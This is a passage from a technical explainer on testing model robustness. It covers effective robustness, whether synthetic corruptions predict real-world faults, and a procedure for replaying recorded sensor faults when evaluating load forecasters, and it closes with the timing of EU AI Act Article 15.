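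Held-out combinations are a good way to detect a model that has learned each operator only separately. The earlier experiment with combined image corruptions shows how large that weakness can be. Held-out combinations are less useful for testing unfamiliar faults. If every simulated gap repeats the last reading, the combinations don't test how the model handles data from a system that records missing values as zero. At least one whole type of fault should therefore be kept out of training too.

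Public combinations of faults can leak into training, just as single faults can. For example, the CCC benchmark described by Wang and colleagues applies image corruptions in pairs, and a developer could train on the same pairs. To prevent this, the tester can draw the combinations at random after the developer has frozen the model. If the developer then changes the model because of the results, the next test needs new combinations.

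### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial damage carries over to natural changes in data. They evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included adversarial attacks and 38 corruptions. The natural ones used unmodified images, such as video frames, objects in unusual scenes, and ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set.

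To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues measured how far a classifier's accuracy on the changed data exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict. They called this effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test, and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the changed data. $\beta$ gives the typical accuracy on the changed data for a given standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by transforming the accuracies to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, then fitting a line to the results of classifiers without special robustness training.

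Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when the data changes, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary classifiers with those standard accuracies typically score 68% and 80% on the changed data, the first classifier has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4. The second is still slightly more accurate on the changed data.

Among classifiers with special robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks. But ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

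Classifiers trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But this training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and on those frames they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks without it. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

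The same idea works for forecasters if the tester fits a line that predicts fault-time error from clean error. Fitting a useful line requires a fairly large group of ordinary models and a real trend. In TS-Fault, where the two errors are almost uncorrelated, the line would be nearly flat, so ranking by effective robustness would be much like ranking by fault-time error.

### Do simulated faults stand in for real ones?

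The study by Taori and colleagues does not settle whether simulated faults predict real ones. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not noisy or blurred ones, so there is little reason to expect resistance to noise to improve a model's results on it. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the artificial and natural changes look alike. A fairer test would compare how models perform on simulated fog and on real fog.

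*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) covers models that label every pixel of an image. It compares their accuracy under simulated corruptions with their accuracy on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. The correlation was between 0.782 and 0.858 for accuracy averaged over classes, and between 0.688 and 0.767 for accuracy over all pixels. The paper concludes that simulated corruptions are a reasonable proxy for real ones.

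These are correlations between raw accuracies, though, and a better model tends to score higher on both tests. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), average accuracy over all the simulated corruptions correlated very strongly with accuracy on ACDC, but accuracy under simulated fog alone, or under simulated brightness changes alone, correlated only weakly. If simulated fog worked because it resembles real fog, its own correlation should have been stronger, at least with the foggy part of ACDC. The average may therefore mostly measure how good the model is in general.

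The evidence is thinner still for forecasting. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* cites recent work arguing that rankings by clean accuracy do not hold in deployment. But TS-Fault, one of the works it cites, uses constructed faults, so it cannot show what happens in deployment. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to rank the same forecasters under both injected and recorded sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues call for such field studies and say that users must validate a forecaster on recorded faults from their own system.

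### Replaying recorded faults

A utility with good logs could run such a study itself:

1. List the fault episodes in the maintenance log, with their start, end, type and affected meters. Do this before looking at any forecasts.
2. Train the forecasters on data from before the first episode and freeze them.
3. Replay the readings exactly as they arrived, because many databases later replace bad values with corrected ones.
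4. Score the forecasts against a trustworthy record of the load, such as a second meter or corrected billing data.
5. For each episode, find fault-free periods with a similar season, weekday and temperature. Inject a simulated fault of the same type, length and position into them.
6. Rank the forecasters by error under recorded faults, under injected faults and on clean data, and compare the rankings.

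The clean ranking is the control. Injection is worth the trouble only if it predicts the recorded ranking better than ordinary testing does. Here are invented errors for five forecasters:

| Forecaster | Clean | Injected faults | Recorded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 8 | 24 | 30 |
| W | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| X | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Y | 12 | 30 | 26 |
| Z | 14 | 27 | 33 |

The rank correlation with the recorded results is 0.7 for the injected faults and 0.4 for the clean data, but five forecasters are far too few to make that difference reliable. The extra error from choosing the wrong forecaster is easier to interpret. If the utility chose by error under injected faults, it would buy W, which has the lowest error under recorded faults, whereas choosing by clean error would lead it to buy V, whose error under recorded faults is 12 higher. The utility can check how stable this result is by resampling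 whole episodes and repeating the calculation.

Recorded faults are biased too, because a log contains only the faults somebody noticed. It will tend to miss meters that froze at plausible values, and it may contain few severe episodes. If the two rankings disagree, the utility should first check whether its simulated gaps have realistic lengths and positions, since a poor simulation could explain the difference.

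Public data might allow a small version of this study now. The Beijing dataset in SensorFault-Bench has real gaps of up to three days in the weather and pollution inputs, filled with the last reading. Where the fine-particle outcome is available, a researcher could compare errors in windows with these gaps to errors after injecting similar gaps into other windows. The researcher would also need to check the outcomes, because 1.34% of the values treated as correct in the available test windows are copies of earlier readings too.

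Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The EU postponed this requirement in 2026, as described in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). It applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law.
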